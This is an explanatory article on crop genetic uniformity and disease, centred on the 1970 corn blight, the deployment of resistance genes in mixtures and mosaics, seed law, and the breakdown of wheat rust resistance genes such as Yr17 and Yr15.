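# Managed Diversity in Agriculture: Variety Mixtures, Multilines and the Deployment of Resistance Genes

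## Crop uniformity, plant disease and the corn blight of 1970

In 1970, an epidemic of southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease, destroyed about 15 percent of the United States corn crop. It became the standard example of the danger of genetic uniformity in crops. Most modern varieties (named, cultivated forms of a crop, also called cultivars) of wheat, barley and rice are nearly uniform genetically. Their plants ripen together and yield well, but a pathogen that can infect one plant can infect all of them. Breeders, farmers and governments limit this risk by mixing varieties in the field, planning where and when to use resistance genes, storing seed in gene banks and watching for new forms of disease.

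### Hybrid corn and the Texas cytoplasm

A corn plant has male flowers in the tassel at the top and female flowers on the ears lower down, and wind carries the pollen. Until the 1920s, US farmers sowed open-pollinated seed, in which every plant was a slightly different cross. Breeders then introduced hybrids. To produce these, they fertilized corn with its own pollen for several generations to get inbred lines of almost identical plants, then crossed two or more lines to get vigorous, fairly uniform offspring. By the end of the 1930s, all the corn in the Corn Belt was hybrid, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison Plant Pathology's *Texas male-sterile cytoplasm Corn* (2025).

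A company that makes hybrid corn seed plants the two parents side by side and has to keep the seed-bearing parent from fertilizing itself. Pulling off its tassels prevents this but requires a great deal of hand labor, which Texas male-sterile cytoplasm made unnecessary. Cytoplasm is the part of a cell outside the nucleus. It contains the mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy and have some genes of their own, and a corn plant inherits it from its mother. In the mid-1930s, P. C. Mangelsdorf, at the Texas Agricultural Experiment Station, found plants without fertile pollen in a corn called Mexican June and in its derivatives. The breeders' note *Cytoplasmic sterility in corn* reports that the cause later proved to lie in the cytoplasm. Wise, Bronson and colleagues (1999), in *The Genetics, Pathology, and Molecular Biology of T-Cytoplasm Male Sterility in Maize*, link the sterility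 to the premature breakdown of a layer of cells in the anther that feeds the developing pollen.

Breeders could move the male sterility of Texas cytoplasm into any inbred. They pollinated a Texas-cytoplasm plant with the chosen inbred, then did the same with its descendants, generation after generation, until the nucleus was that of the inbred and only the cytoplasm was Texan. Farmers' fields need pollen, so the other parent of the hybrid supplied a nuclear gene that restored fertility. Hybrids with quite different pedigrees therefore came to share one cytoplasm. Bauer, in *The Corn Blight Problem*, puts the share of the 1970 corn crop with this cytoplasm at an estimated 85 to 90 percent.

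### Race T and the protein URF13

Until 1969 southern corn leaf blight was a minor disease in the United States, caused by a form of the fungus *Cochliobolus heterostrophus* (*Helminthosporium maydis* in the older literature) now called race O. Pathologists usually divide a pathogen into races by the resistance genes each can overcome, but they defined the new race, race T, by its ability to attack plants with Texas cytoplasm.

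Haridas, González and colleagues (2023), in *T-Toxin Virulence Genes*, sequenced two strains of race O and four of race T. Race T has about a million extra letters of DNA, including ten known genes for making a compound called T-toxin, all of which race O lacks. The genes are arranged the same way in every race T strain, which suggests that race T arose only once, although nobody knows when, or where the extra DNA came from.

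The toxin acts on URF13, a protein found only in Texas-cytoplasm corn. The gene for it, T-*urf13*, formed when parts of two mitochondrial genes joined. *Transformation and analysis of tobacco plant var Petit havana with T-urf13 gene* explains that URF13 lies in the inner mitochondrial membrane and that plants that have it are both male-sterile and sensitive to the toxin. When T-toxin binds to URF13, pores open in the membrane, ions leak through, and the mitochondria stop supplying energy. The male sterility that saved seed companies labor was therefore tied to the same protein that made the corn vulnerable to the toxin.

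Comstock, in *Interactions of Corn Tissues with Helminthosporium Blight Fungi*, found seedlings with Texas cytoplasm at least 80 times more sensitive to the toxin than seedlings with normal cytoplasm. Comstock could detect no difference in tolerance among 17 lines with Texas cytoplasm, so any variation in their nuclear genes gave them no measurable protection. A. L. Hooker, a plant pathologist at the University of Illinois, had seen the problem in the spring of 1970. In a statement quoted in AgWeb's *When the Corn Died*, Hooker granted that the industry used many different inbreds. A count of pedigrees would therefore have made the crop look reasonably diverse.

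### The warnings

Texas-cytoplasm corn had already failed in the Philippines. In *Altered Harvest*, a book critical of the seed industry, Doyle (1985) dates the first damage there to 1957, in hybrids bred from US inbreds. Villareal studied the problem in a master's thesis, *The effect of "T" cytoplasm on susceptibility to helminthosporium leaf spot* (1963). Breeders at the University of the Philippines made the same crosses in both directions, producing offspring with comparable nuclear genes but different cytoplasm. On a disease scale from 0 to 5, mature plants with normal cytoplasm scored 0.2 or less, while those with Texas cytoplasm scored 5. The breeders attributed the susceptibility to the cytoplasm itself, and in tests that included 52 open-pollinated varieties they found no gene that cancelled it.

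By Doyle's account, two American scientists followed this up. Donald Duvick, of the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred, wrote in 1965 that nobody had noted such a difference in the United States. He suggested that Texas-cytoplasm plants were merely less vigorous and that Philippine conditions made this weakness worse. Hooker had tested the suspect inbreds with both kinds of cytoplasm in 1963 and seen no difference, because the fungus in those tests was not race T. The results went unpublished. Duvick later told Minnesota Public Radio's *Crop seeds, part 1* (1984) that breeders had not known of the susceptibility. That is fair only in the sense that they had read of it but had not believed it applied to them.

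A second warning came from Wisconsin and concerned a different disease, yellow leaf blight. In 1968, a cool and wet year, it damaged the Texas-cytoplasm rows in seed producers' fields but barely affected the male parents beside them. Gayle Worf and Deane Arny, of the University of Wisconsin, then planted inbreds that differed only in their cytoplasm, and only the Texas versions were susceptible. (The fungus responsible makes a toxin of its own, and *Clues to an Evolutionary Mystery* (Condon, Elliott and colleagues, 2018) describes it as having the same specificity as race T.) In an account published by University of Wisconsin–Madison Plant Pathology, Worf recalled that he advised seed producers that fall to return to normal cytoplasm for vulnerable sites. He said the chief distributor of inbred seed stood up and asked whether the young man knew what he was saying.

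How much blame the industry deserves is still disputed. Balint-Kurti and Pataky (2024), in *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic*, argue that the epidemic was an unlucky consequence of a useful technology rather than the grievous error it is usually said to be. They seem to be right about race T itself, since Hooker's group had it in culture only by September 1969, when the seed for 1970 was already growing in the fields. Their case is weaker for the cytoplasm in general, because the Wisconsin results came two seasons before the epidemic and one company, Funk Brothers, had by Doyle's account begun returning to an older kind of hybrid as early as 1968.

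### The epidemic

An epidemic requires a susceptible host, a pathogen able to infect it and suitable weather. Bauer observes that all three were present in 1970. A fungal spore needs only a film of moisture to enter a leaf. A tan lesion forms and releases new spores, which rain splashes onto higher leaves and wind carries to other plants and fields. According to Doyle, a generation takes about ten days. The fungus therefore goes through many cycles of infection in one season, and a small infection in spring can ruin a crop by August. Cereal rusts and mildews and rice blast also go through many cycles in a season.

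The first report came from southern Florida in February. By late May the disease was heavy in southern Alabama and Mississippi, and moist winds then carried it into the Corn Belt, where farmers had already planted. It had reached Minnesota, Michigan and Ontario by the end of August.

The size of the loss is less certain than the often-repeated figure of 15 percent suggests. The harvest fell about 700 million bushels short of an original forecast of 4.8 billion, but Bauer attributes part of that gap to drought. *Southern Corn Leaf Blight* (Bruns, 2017) puts the loss at 15 percent and $1.0 billion, while Balint-Kurti and Pataky put it at 16 percent, or about $8 billion in current terms. The damage was very uneven. A map in Agricultural Biodiversity Weblog's *mapping the 1970 corn blight* (2012) compares each county's yield with its expected yield, and shows heavy losses in the southeast but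 normal or better harvests in the north and west. Some southern states lost more than half their corn. Stored grain from earlier years covered much of the shortfall, so consumers noticed little. The biologist H. Garrison Wilkes, whom Doyle quotes, thought the same failure would have been disastrous in Guatemala or Kenya, where people got half their calories from corn.

### The return to normal cytoplasm

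Seed companies already had resistant corn in 1970. A male-sterile inbred cannot pollinate itself, so breeders maintain it by crossing it with a normal-cytoplasm version of the same line, and these normal versions were resistant. The companies had too little of this seed, however, and grew more over the winter in Mexico, Hawaii and Argentina. By the spring of 1971 they still had enough new resistant seed for only about 23 percent of the nation's corn.

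Seed companies rationed the new resistant seed, sending much of it to the South as a buffer against the disease's northward spread. In the Midwest they sold blends that were supposedly half resistant and half susceptible, though one farmer complained that the blight-free half could not be found. Farmers in the drier west and the cooler north got susceptible seed.

The small losses in 1971 are poor evidence that the rationing worked. Bauer considers the weather the most important factor. A warm, dry spring allowed early planting, and a cool, dry spell from mid-July to mid-August held the fungus back. In late August less than 20 percent of the acreage in the Corn Belt test area had moderate or severe infection, and the year's yields set a record. By 1972 there was enough resistant seed for everyone. Bruns recounts that the companies had gone back to normal cytoplasm and detasseling. The National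 Academy of Sciences had also published a study of how vulnerable other crops were. South African breeders withdrew Texas cytoplasm after an outbreak there in 1974, according to the review *Recent advances in the population biology and management of maize foliar fungal pathogens*.

### Resistance genes and races

In most crop diseases, the decisive genes are in the plant's nucleus, and breeders look for genes that confer resistance. A major resistance gene is a single gene that stops the pathogen races it recognizes but does little against others. Harold Flor worked out the rule behind this, the gene-for-gene relationship, in the 1940s through experiments on flax and its rust fungus. Each resistance gene in the plant corresponds to one gene in the pathogen, now called an avirulence gene. *It's Complicated*, a review of engineered disease resistance, explains that when both genes are present,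 the plant recognizes the pathogen and defends itself. If either is missing, the plant does not recognize the pathogen and disease follows. Geneticists have found more than 30 of these gene pairs in flax and its rust alone.

Most known resistance genes encode receptors inside the plant cell. A pathogen's avirulence genes typically encode proteins that it releases into the plant to aid infection. According to *The past, present and future of breeding rust resistant wheat*, a rust overcomes a resistance gene when a mutation alters the matching avirulence gene so that the receptor no longer recognizes the protein. The pathogen is then virulent for that resistance gene, meaning it can infect plants that carry it.

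With two resistance genes, R1 and R2, there are four kinds of plant and four races:

| Race of the pathogen | Plant with neither gene | Plant with R1 | Plant with R2 | Plant with R1 and R2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race 0: both avirulence genes intact | infected | resistant | resistant | resistant |
| Race 1: virulence for R1 only | infected | infected | resistant | resistant |
| Race 2: virulence for R2 only | infected | resistant | infected | resistant |
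| Race 1,2: virulence for both | infected | infected | infected | infected |

One recognized pair is enough to stop an infection, so only race 1,2 can infect a plant with both genes. A race like this, which can overcome several of the resistance genes in use, is called a complex race. In flax rust the avirulence genes are dominant. One working copy is enough for recognition, so a strain with two copies must lose both to become virulent. Dominance is the rule, but *Association mapping with a diverse population of Puccinia graminis f. sp. tritici* cites several cases in wheat stripe rust in which avirulence is recessive.

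Race T of the corn fungus does not fit the table. It gained toxin genes, whereas a rust typically loses a protein that the plant recognizes, and the corn was vulnerable because it had URF13 rather than because it lacked a resistance gene. The result for the farmer is much the same, since in both cases a genetic change in the fungus exposes every plant of the same type.

Partial resistance slows a disease without stopping it, and is often controlled by several genes. Resistance to race O in corn is an example. Fewer spores infect the plant, or the lesions grow more slowly and release fewer new spores. The effect looks modest on a single leaf but compounds over a season. Suppose a disease goes through twelve ten-day generations between May and the end of August, and each lesion produces five more. One lesion then has about 244 million descendants in the twelfth generation. If partial resistance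 halves the number of new lesions each one produces, to two and a half, the total in that generation is about 60,000. Real epidemics slow down as healthy leaf tissue runs out, so these figures illustrate the principle and are not forecasts.

### Where diversity can be kept

The two genes in the table also illustrate where growers and breeders can keep diversity. Breeders can combine R1 and R2 in a single plant, called a pyramid or stack.

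A farmer can sow R1 and R2 plants together within a field, so that race 1 can infect only some of the neighboring plants. The field is a variety mixture if the plants belong to distinct varieties of one crop, and a multiline if breeders have made the lines nearly identical except for their resistance genes. The varieties or lines are called components. The seed blends of 1971 were a hurried version of this approach that combined two cytoplasms instead of two resistance genes.

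Diversity between fields means that one farm grows R1 and the next grows R2. In this mosaic, race 1 may destroy whole fields while others escape. Growers can also vary resistance between seasons by replacing R1 with R2, either on a schedule or after R1 has failed, as US seed companies did when they replaced Texas cytoplasm after 1970.

Finally, R2 may exist only in storage, in a breeder's collection or in a gene bank, where each catalogued sample is called an accession. Stored seed cannot protect a crop already in the ground, and it takes time to multiply. Normal-cytoplasm inbreds were available throughout the epidemic, but it took until 1972 to supply normal-cytoplasm seed to every farmer who wanted it.

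## Why farmers, processors and seed law favor uniform varieties

American seed companies stopped using Texas cytoplasm after 1970 but kept producing uniform hybrids, and farmers kept buying them. Uniformity has practical advantages for nearly everyone who handles a crop. Anyone who gives it up loses those advantages immediately but benefits only if a new pathogen race appears, and much of that benefit goes to other people.

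### The field, the mill and the breeder

A combine harvester usually crosses a grain field once. If half the plants are ripe and the rest need another week, the farmer can cut now and pay to dry the damp grain, or wait and risk losing ripe grain to wind and rain. Spraying is also harder to time, because many sprays work best at a particular stage of growth. The farmer can reduce these costs by mixing only varieties that ripen together, but that leaves fewer to choose from.

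The yield advantage of the best variety is often a bigger obstacle. Suppose the best of four wheat varieties yields 10 tons per hectare and the others yield 9.6, 9.4 and 9.2. In a year without disease, a farmer who plants each on a quarter of the land, in separate fields, averages 9.55 tons per hectare, 4.5 percent less than if the best variety were planted everywhere. This somewhat overstates the loss, because rankings change with the weather and nobody knows before sowing which variety will yield the most. Still, farmers who read the same trial results tend to pick the same variety.

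Maltsters soak barley, let it sprout and then dry it. If a batch contains varieties that sprout at different rates, some kernels sprout too much while others have barely changed, so maltsters prefer to buy barley of a single named variety. Their objections helped to end East Germany's program of barley mixtures. Millers are more flexible and routinely blend wheats to reach a target protein content, but they prefer to do the blending themselves, using lots whose properties they know. A processor who dislikes a mixed load can pay less for it or refuse it, so the farmer bears the cost.

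The problem for breeders is that developing, testing and registering a variety costs much the same whether farmers sow it on a thousand hectares or a million. If ten varieties share a market instead of five, each earns half as much on average to cover that cost. Breeders pay the cost up front and try to recover it through seed prices or royalties, so farmers end up paying for part of the wider choice.

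### Distinctness, uniformity and stability

Seed law adds a formal requirement for uniformity to these commercial pressures. In 1961 several European states signed a convention that created the International Union for the Protection of New Varieties of Plants (UPOV, from its French initials). The convention gives the breeder of a new variety exclusive rights over it for a limited time, somewhat as a patent does for an invention. To qualify, the variety must be distinct, uniform and stable. It is distinct if it clearly differs from every other variety whose existence is common knowledge. It is uniform if its plants are sufficiently alike in their relevant characteristics, allowing for the way the crop reproduces. (Examiners therefore tolerate more variation in rye, which cross-pollinates, than in wheat, which mostly pollinates itself.) It is stable if those characteristics stay the same after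 repeated propagation.

A breeder cannot hold exclusive rights to a variety that fails these tests, but the UPOV convention does not prohibit the sale of its seed. EU marketing directives dating from the 1960s, however, restrict the sale of most farm seed to varieties on official lists, and a variety normally has to be distinct, uniform and stable to be listed. The EU is now replacing those directives. The compromise text of the new law, in the Council of the EU's *Regulation on plant reproductive material* (2026), still lets suppliers sell only registered varieties, with listed exceptions. It also requires the European Commission to take UPOV's guidelines into account when it sets the detailed tests for each species.

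A population bred to vary and change so that it can adapt fails these tests. Suppose a breeder crosses ten wheats in many combinations, mixes the offspring and gives the seed to farmers, who resow part of each harvest. The plants differ in height and ear shape, so the population is not uniform. Plants that suit the local soil and resist the local diseases leave more seed, so the population's makeup shifts from year to year and it is not stable. Distinctness is hard to examine because the population has no fixed description to compare with other varieties.

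Passing the tests is poor evidence that a variety is safe from disease. Examiners of cereals look mainly at visible traits, so two wheats with different ears can count as distinct even if they rely on the same resistance gene, much as corn hybrids with different pedigrees shared Texas cytoplasm. A long official list of varieties may therefore contain little of the kind of diversity that stops an epidemic. A multiline could in principle look quite uniform while its lines carry different resistance genes.

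The tests do protect farmers from buying the wrong seed. Seed of a good variety looks much like seed of a bad one, and a buyer may not notice the mistake for months. The preamble to the compromise text justifies registration as a way to let users make informed decisions, and calls for records that allow authorities to trace and withdraw faulty seed. Euroseeds (2026), the European seed industry's association, welcomed the decision to keep registration, quality requirements and traceability in the new law. Traceability also helps against disease. When a new race of a pathogen overcomes a named variety's resistance, advisers can warn its growers and recommend a variety with different resistance. They cannot advise as precisely on a population whose makeup nobody has recorded.

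### Legal room for mixtures and variable populations

A mixture of registered varieties avoids the main legal obstacle, because each component has already passed the tests on its own. The compromise text allows suppliers to sell such mixtures if an authority has approved them as mixers. Suppliers need equipment that produces the stated ratio of varieties in every container, a person responsible for the work, and records of each mixture and its intended use. For mixtures that contain certified seed, which has passed official or officially supervised inspections, they must also send the authority a list of the components and their ratios.

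The organic farming law, Regulation 2018/848, has allowed variable populations to be sold since 2022. It covers organic heterogeneous material, meaning a group of plants of one species that share some visible characteristics but differ greatly from one another. The group must be neither a variety nor a mixture of varieties. The supplier notifies the authorities and describes the material and how it was bred, instead of registering a variety. The ten-parent wheat population could be sold in this way, provided the supplier produced it under organic rules. The new seed law leaves this material to the organic law, and organic farmers welcomed that decision, as FoodIngredientsFirst reported in June 2026.

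The new law also relaxes the requirements for two classes of registered variety. Conservation varieties are traditional or newly bred varieties adapted to a particular region. Locally adapted varieties are recent products of selection under natural or farm conditions, and for crops grown from seed the definition requires reduced uniformity. Authorities may register both from a description obtained without the three tests. *Controversial ‘seeds’ regulation set for adoption* (Meshaka, 2026) reports that suppliers will be able to sell conservation varieties throughout the EU instead of only in their region or country of origin. Farmers may also exchange seed, but only locally, in small quantities and not for money, and only if the variety is not under breeders' rights.

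The United States has no compulsory national list of varieties, and its seed law relies more on labels. Under the Federal Seed Act, which covers seed shipped between states, the label must give the percentage by weight of each component that makes up more than 5 percent of the bag. For crops usually labeled by variety, the seller may name the variety or print "variety not stated." State laws can be stricter. A company can therefore sell a blend without first putting its components on an official list, but the buyer may learn less about what is in it.

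The European reform has been slow. The Commission proposed it in July 2023, and negotiators for the Council and Parliament reached a deal on June 15, 2026, after three rounds of political talks and 32 technical meetings (Council of the EU, *Regulation on the production and marketing of plant reproductive material*, 2026). Parliament's agriculture committee approved the deal on June 29, and the member states' representatives approved it on July 8. Writing in August, Meshaka expected the full Parliament to vote in September or October. The new rules will apply four years after the law enters into force, in autumn 2030 at the earliest, and the old directives govern seed sales until then.

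Even advocates of diversity disagree about the deal. The Austrian seed-saving association ARCHE NOAH welcomed "long-overdue openings for diversity" in its press release *EU seed law* (2026), while the peasant farmers' organization ECVC wants Parliament to reject the text. Varieties of nearly all field crops must still pass a further examination of their value for sustainable cultivation and use. Meshaka reports that ARCHE NOAH objects to this examination because it still depends mainly on yield and neglects organic and low-input farming. If that is right, a variety with unusual resistance but a slightly lower yield could pass the three tests and still fail to reach the market.

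### The epidemic risk that farmers impose on one another

Making diverse seed easier to sell does not give farmers a reason to buy it. A farmer who plants the popular variety keeps all of its extra yield, but also enlarges the area on which a matching race can multiply, and many of the spores from an infected field land on other people's crops. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit of one person's choice that falls on others.

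A simple model shows how far private and common interests can diverge. Suppose a popular wheat yields 0.3 tons per hectare more than an alternative immune to the disease, but loses 2 tons per hectare in an epidemic. Let *s* be the popular wheat's share of the region's land, and let the chance of an epidemic in any year be 0.2*s*, which reaches 20 percent if everyone grows the popular wheat. The expected loss on each hectare of that wheat is then 0.2*s* × 2 = 0.4*s* tons.

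One farmer's choice hardly affects *s*, the popular wheat's share of the region's wheat area. Each farmer will therefore plant it as long as the expected loss, 0.4*s*, is less than the extra yield, 0.3, and its share will rise to 75 percent. At that share the expected loss cancels the extra yield, and on average the farmers do no better than if they had all grown the alternative. The net gain per hectare across the region is *s*(0.3 − 0.4*s*), which is greatest at a share of 37.5 percent, half of what free choice produces.

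These numbers are invented, and others would justify uniformity. If the popular wheat yielded at least 0.8 tons more, the region would do best to plant only that wheat and accept the epidemics. Large yield gains do occur. The short-strawed wheats of the Green Revolution could carry heavy, well-fertilized ears without falling over, and helped raise harvests sharply in India and Pakistan from the late 1960s. Those countries would have produced much less food if a policy had kept farmers on older wheats for the sake of diversity.

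### Wheat rust in Pakistan's Punjab

The choice between yield and diversity is harder once most farmers already grow modern varieties. Heisey, Smale and colleagues (1997), in *Wheat rusts and the costs of genetic diversity in the Punjab*, studied this choice for wheat rusts in Pakistan's Punjab. They treated rust resistance as an impure public good because it protects the grower's own crop and also reduces the disease that reaches neighbors, who benefit whether or not they helped to pay for it. Farmers therefore have some reason to plant resistant varieties, but less than the benefit to the whole region would justify.

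Heisey and colleagues described two ways farmers fall short. They may grow wheats that yield well but are susceptible to rust, or many of them may grow wheats whose resistance has a similar genetic basis, which leaves them all exposed to the same new race of rust. The second problem seems harder to correct because each farmer has sensibly chosen a resistant variety. The danger comes from their combined choices, and a farmer who knows only the names of the varieties cannot recognize it.

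They argued that expected losses would fall if breeders released wheats with more varied genetic backgrounds, if farmers planted a wider range of wheats across the region, or if the resistant wheats in use changed over time. These policies involve trade-offs in yield. For example, spreading the crop over more varieties moves land from the highest-yielding wheat to lower-yielding ones. The region gives up some grain every year, like an insurance premium, and benefits only when rust attacks.

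Smale, Hartell and colleagues (1998), in *The Contribution of Genetic Resources and Diversity to Wheat Production*, used a statistical model of yields in the Punjab that separates effects on average yield from effects on how much yield varies. In irrigated areas, average yields were higher where farmers concentrated their land on fewer varieties. This does not prove that concentration raised yields, since farmers plant more of a variety when it yields well. Data from years without a severe epidemic would also show the gains from concentration but few of the risks.

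The other study, *The Contribution of Genetic Resources and Diversity to Wheat Productivity* (Hartell, Smale and colleagues, 1997), examined pedigrees and how quickly farmers replaced old varieties. Growing less closely related varieties and replacing them faster both seemed likely to make the region's total yield more stable. Where other constraints kept farmers from getting the full potential of their wheat, however, better crop management seemed likely to raise yields more than any change in diversity. The two results are compatible, because a region can grow only a few varieties and still choose unrelated ones and replace them often. This approach would probably reduce yields less than planting many inferior varieties, but it depends on breeders having the next resistant wheat ready before rust overcomes the current one.

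## How resistance genes are defeated, and which ones last

Some resistance genes have protected crops for decades and others for two or three years. How long a gene lasts depends largely on the gene and the pathogen's biology, but also on how much land farmers plant with it.

### The boom-and-bust cycle

The boom begins when a breeder releases a variety with a new major resistance gene. The variety stays free of disease and needs less fungicide, so more farmers plant it. Other breeders cross it into their own lines, and soon many varieties rely on the same gene.

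After a new resistance gene is introduced, the pathogen keeps multiplying on susceptible varieties, and random mutations occasionally produce a virulent spore, one that can infect plants carrying the gene. *Pathogen Population Genetics, Evolutionary Potential, and Durable Resistance* (McDonald and Linde, 2002) gives the example of a mutation rate of one in 100,000, at which a population of 1 million should contain about 10 mutants and a population of 100 million about 1,000. A mutant has no advantage on a susceptible plant, but on the resistant variety it has almost no competition. Its descendants multiply until they dominate the population and the gene no longer protects the crop. Virulent spores can also blow in from another region. Growers then spray more or switch to a variety with a different gene, and the cycle starts again. China has had 15 major epidemics of wheat yellow rust since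 the 1950s. According to *Virulence Characterization of Puccinia striiformis f. sp. tritici in China in 2020*, these epidemics destroyed about 14 billion kilograms of wheat and forced growers to replace their main varieties seven times.

A simple model shows why planting a gene more widely speeds its defeat. Let *s* be the share of the crop that carries the gene, and suppose spores land at random. Avirulent spores can infect only the remaining share, 1 − *s*, while virulent spores can infect every plant. The ratio of virulent to avirulent spores therefore grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*) in each generation. If one spore in a million starts out virulent, virulent spores make up half the population after about 131 generations when *s* is 10 percent, 32 when it is 35 percent and 17 when it is 55 percent. At ten generations a year, that is about 13 years, three years and less than two years.

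The planted share, *s*, matters even more if virulent spores reproduce less well than avirulent ones on plants both can infect. If they reproduce 10 percent less well, the ratio of virulent to avirulent spores changes by a factor of 0.9/(1 − *s*), so virulence can spread only when more than a tenth of the crop carries the gene.

The model assumes that virulent spores already exist. If they still have to arise by mutation, a very large resistant area can help resistance last. In simulations from *Mosaics, mixtures, rotations or pyramiding*, when mutations were rare, major genes survived more often if resistant varieties occupied either a small or a large share of the fields. A large share probably helps because the few remaining susceptible plants support too few spores for the necessary mutation to be likely. This protection would not last long if the wind brought in virulent spores.

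### Yr17 in northern Europe

Yellow rust, or stripe rust, is a fungal disease of wheat in cool climates. Breeders crossed wheat with a wild grass to get resistance to eyespot, a stem disease, and the cross also brought in Yr17, a gene for resistance to yellow rust. The first French variety with Yr17 dates from 1976, and another covered 5 to 7 percent of French wheat land in the late 1980s. Nobody in Europe reported yellow rust that could overcome the gene until 1994.

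Bayles, Flath and colleagues (2000), in *Breakdown of the Yr17 resistance to yellow rust of wheat*, compared surveys from four countries. In 1993 varieties with Yr17 covered about 1 percent of the wheat area in Britain and Denmark. Their share peaked at about 55 percent in Denmark in 1996 and 35 percent in Britain in 1997. Pathologists found the first virulent samples in both countries in 1994, and by 1997 nearly all British samples were virulent. Yr17 had been in commercial varieties for 18 years without a reported failure, then failed within about four years of becoming popular.

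Yr17 covered a larger share of the wheat area in Denmark than in Britain but did not fail any sooner there. Surveyors found no more virulent samples there in 1995 and no rust at all in 1996, but in 1997 virulence jumped to nearly 100 percent. Bayles and colleagues suggest that the other genes in each variety explain part of the delay. Britain's main Yr17 variety, Brigadier, had the lowest possible rating for yellow rust resistance once Yr17 failed, so the virulent race multiplied quickly on it. Denmark's main variety, Hussar, had moderate partial resistance. The sudden jump in Denmark is also consistent with spores arriving from Britain.

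Germany grew almost no Yr17 wheat, and in France its share stayed below 5 percent until 1998. Virulence nevertheless appeared in both countries in 1997, and its frequency exceeded 70 percent by 1999. The most likely source was again spores from abroad. The race that became most common could also overcome several older resistance genes, so it could spread on varieties without Yr17. French and German breeders lost much of the value of a gene their farmers had barely used. The virulence percentages may be too high, because collectors paid particular attention to varieties that had previously been resistant.

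### Yr15 and the British outbreak of 2025

Yr15 lasted much longer. Breeders transferred it to bread wheat from its relative wild emmer in the late 1980s and used it widely from the late 1990s. It stopped almost every known race of yellow rust. The Global Rust Reference Center in Denmark had tested thousands of samples from more than 50 countries and found only one that could overcome Yr15, in 2002, according to Aarhus University's *Yr15-virulence in Yellow Rust Confirmed in Continental Europe* (2025).

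In late March 2025, yellow rust appeared on supposedly resistant wheat varieties in an unsprayed trial near Sunderland, in northeast England. AHDB's *Major winter wheat yellow rust resistance gene fails* (2025) describes similar failures in southern Scotland and then down England's east coast as far as East Anglia. In early April, AHDB, the farmer-funded board that publishes Britain's recommended variety lists, warned growers to stop relying on its yellow rust ratings. Laboratory tests then confirmed that the fungus could infect a wheat line carrying the resistance gene Yr15.

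By then British farmers depended heavily on Yr15. In *Winter Wheat Yellow Rust in Spring 2025* (2025), the crop research institute Niab estimates that varieties with the gene made up 58.7 percent of the certified seed market for the 2025 harvest. Varieties known to lack it made up 11.3 percent, and Niab had not tested the rest. Niab argues that planting Yr15 so widely put enormous pressure on the fungus to overcome it. One of the infected crops was a blend of KWS Dawsum and Champion. Both varieties carry Yr15, so mixing them did not protect the crop once the fungus had overcome that gene.

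The virulent race seems to have arisen from a fungus already common in Europe. Davis, Chia and colleagues (2025), in *First Large-Scale Breakdown of Yr15 Resistance to Wheat Yellow Rust*, sequenced the active genes of two virulent samples and placed both within an established group called Warrior(-). The original Warrior race had surprised breeders by how fast it spread. The rust specialist Mogens Hovmøller recalled in CPM's *The quest to quell the shapeshifter* (2017) that it appeared in many European countries in the same season. By June 2025, his laboratory had confirmed Yr15 virulence on the continent too.

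Niab's *Wheat Rusts* (2026) reports that about three-quarters of the 24 British samples from 2025 that pathologists tested in detail were virulent for Yr15, and that the race was already established again early in 2026. These figures do not show how much grain was lost. AHDB noted that the dry spring helped farmers to spray on time, and that some varieties had other genes that slowed the disease in adult plants. Its variety ratings normally combine three to five years of data, but for the next list it used only the 2025 results, because Yr15 could still stop the fungus in earlier years.

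Growers have begun to switch to other varieties. Jones (2026), in *Cereals 2026*, reported that more seed of feed wheats with good yellow rust resistance would be available for autumn sowing. In November, FarmingUK's *New wheat hits 100% untreated yield benchmark in AHDB crop lists* (2026) described a variety that yielded as much without fungicide as the standard varieties did with it. Such a wheat could spread quickly and start another boom.

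Breeders are also looking for replacement genes. In *Watkins landraces contain novel sources of Puccinia striiformis f. sp. tritici (Pst)*, Lewis and Saunders exposed 33 traditional wheats to a fungus that could overcome Yr15, and 32 resisted it. Yr5 still stopped the British samples of the fungus, but races that can overcome it are emerging in Türkiye. *Evaluation of the Potential Risk Posed by Emerging Yr5-Virulent and Predominant Races* assesses the risk from these races.

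### Durable resistance

Roy Johnson, a plant pathologist in Cambridge, England, set out the usual definition of durable resistance in *Durable Resistance* (1981). Resistance is durable if it remains effective through prolonged, widespread use in conditions that favor the disease. This excludes a gene that lasts only because few farmers use it, as Yr17 did at first, or because the weather rarely suits the pathogen.

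*Durable Resistance to Crop Pathogens* points out that the definition provides no objective measurement, since people can disagree about what counts as prolonged or widespread. Deciding when a gene has failed is also a matter of judgment. If 5 percent of spores are virulent, the gene still prevents most infections, but the model above suggests it may not do so for long. *Combining Selective Pressures to Enhance the Durability of Disease Resistance Genes* calls the choice of threshold arbitrary and dependent on social and economic circumstances.

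A more practical difficulty is that breeders learn whether resistance is durable only after farmers have used it for years. Trials before release cannot replace that experience, because a few plots expose a variety to far fewer spores than a million hectares would. Even resistance with a long record can fail. In 2020, Yr15 would have met most readings of Johnson's definition, after two decades of wide use in a region where yellow rust is common. Sr31, a gene against wheat stem rust, had also protected crops for decades before the race group Ug99 overcame it.

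### Barley mlo and wheat Lr34

Barley's *mlo* resistance has been unusually durable against powdery mildew, a fungus that tends to overcome major resistance genes quickly. The normal gene, *Mlo*, encodes a membrane protein that the fungus needs to enter leaf cells easily. In plants with two defective copies, written *mlo*, the cells form thick deposits in their walls at the points of attack, and the fungus rarely gets through. This resistance does not depend on the plant recognizing a fungal protein, so the fungus cannot defeat it by altering one and would need another way into the cell.

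European breeders have used *mlo* in spring barley since 1979, and no mildew race has defeated it on a large scale. Its side effects made it difficult to use at first. The defense reaction can start without an attack, leaving small spots of dead tissue, and leaves may age prematurely. Early *mlo* lines yielded slightly less as a result, and breeders had to select for other genes that reduced the damage. In laboratory tests, *mlo* barley has also been more susceptible to the blast fungus.

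The wheat gene *Lr34* gives only partial resistance, mainly in adult plants. *Quantitative Resistance to Plant Pathogens in Pyramiding Strategies for Durable Crop Protection* lists it as effective against leaf rust, yellow rust and powdery mildew. The gene encodes a transporter, a protein that moves substances across a cell membrane. This protein can transport the plant hormone abscisic acid, but how this slows several different fungi is still uncertain. Breeders have used *Lr34* for about a century, and no known race has overcome it. The tips of the upper leaves die early in plants with the gene, which helps breeders identify them. In some disease-free trials, these plants also yielded slightly less.

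Johnson concluded in *Classical Plant Breeding for Durable Resistance to Diseases* that durable resistance has no single genetic model. *mlo* is a single gene with a strong effect, while *Lr34* usually needs other partial-resistance genes to keep disease low.

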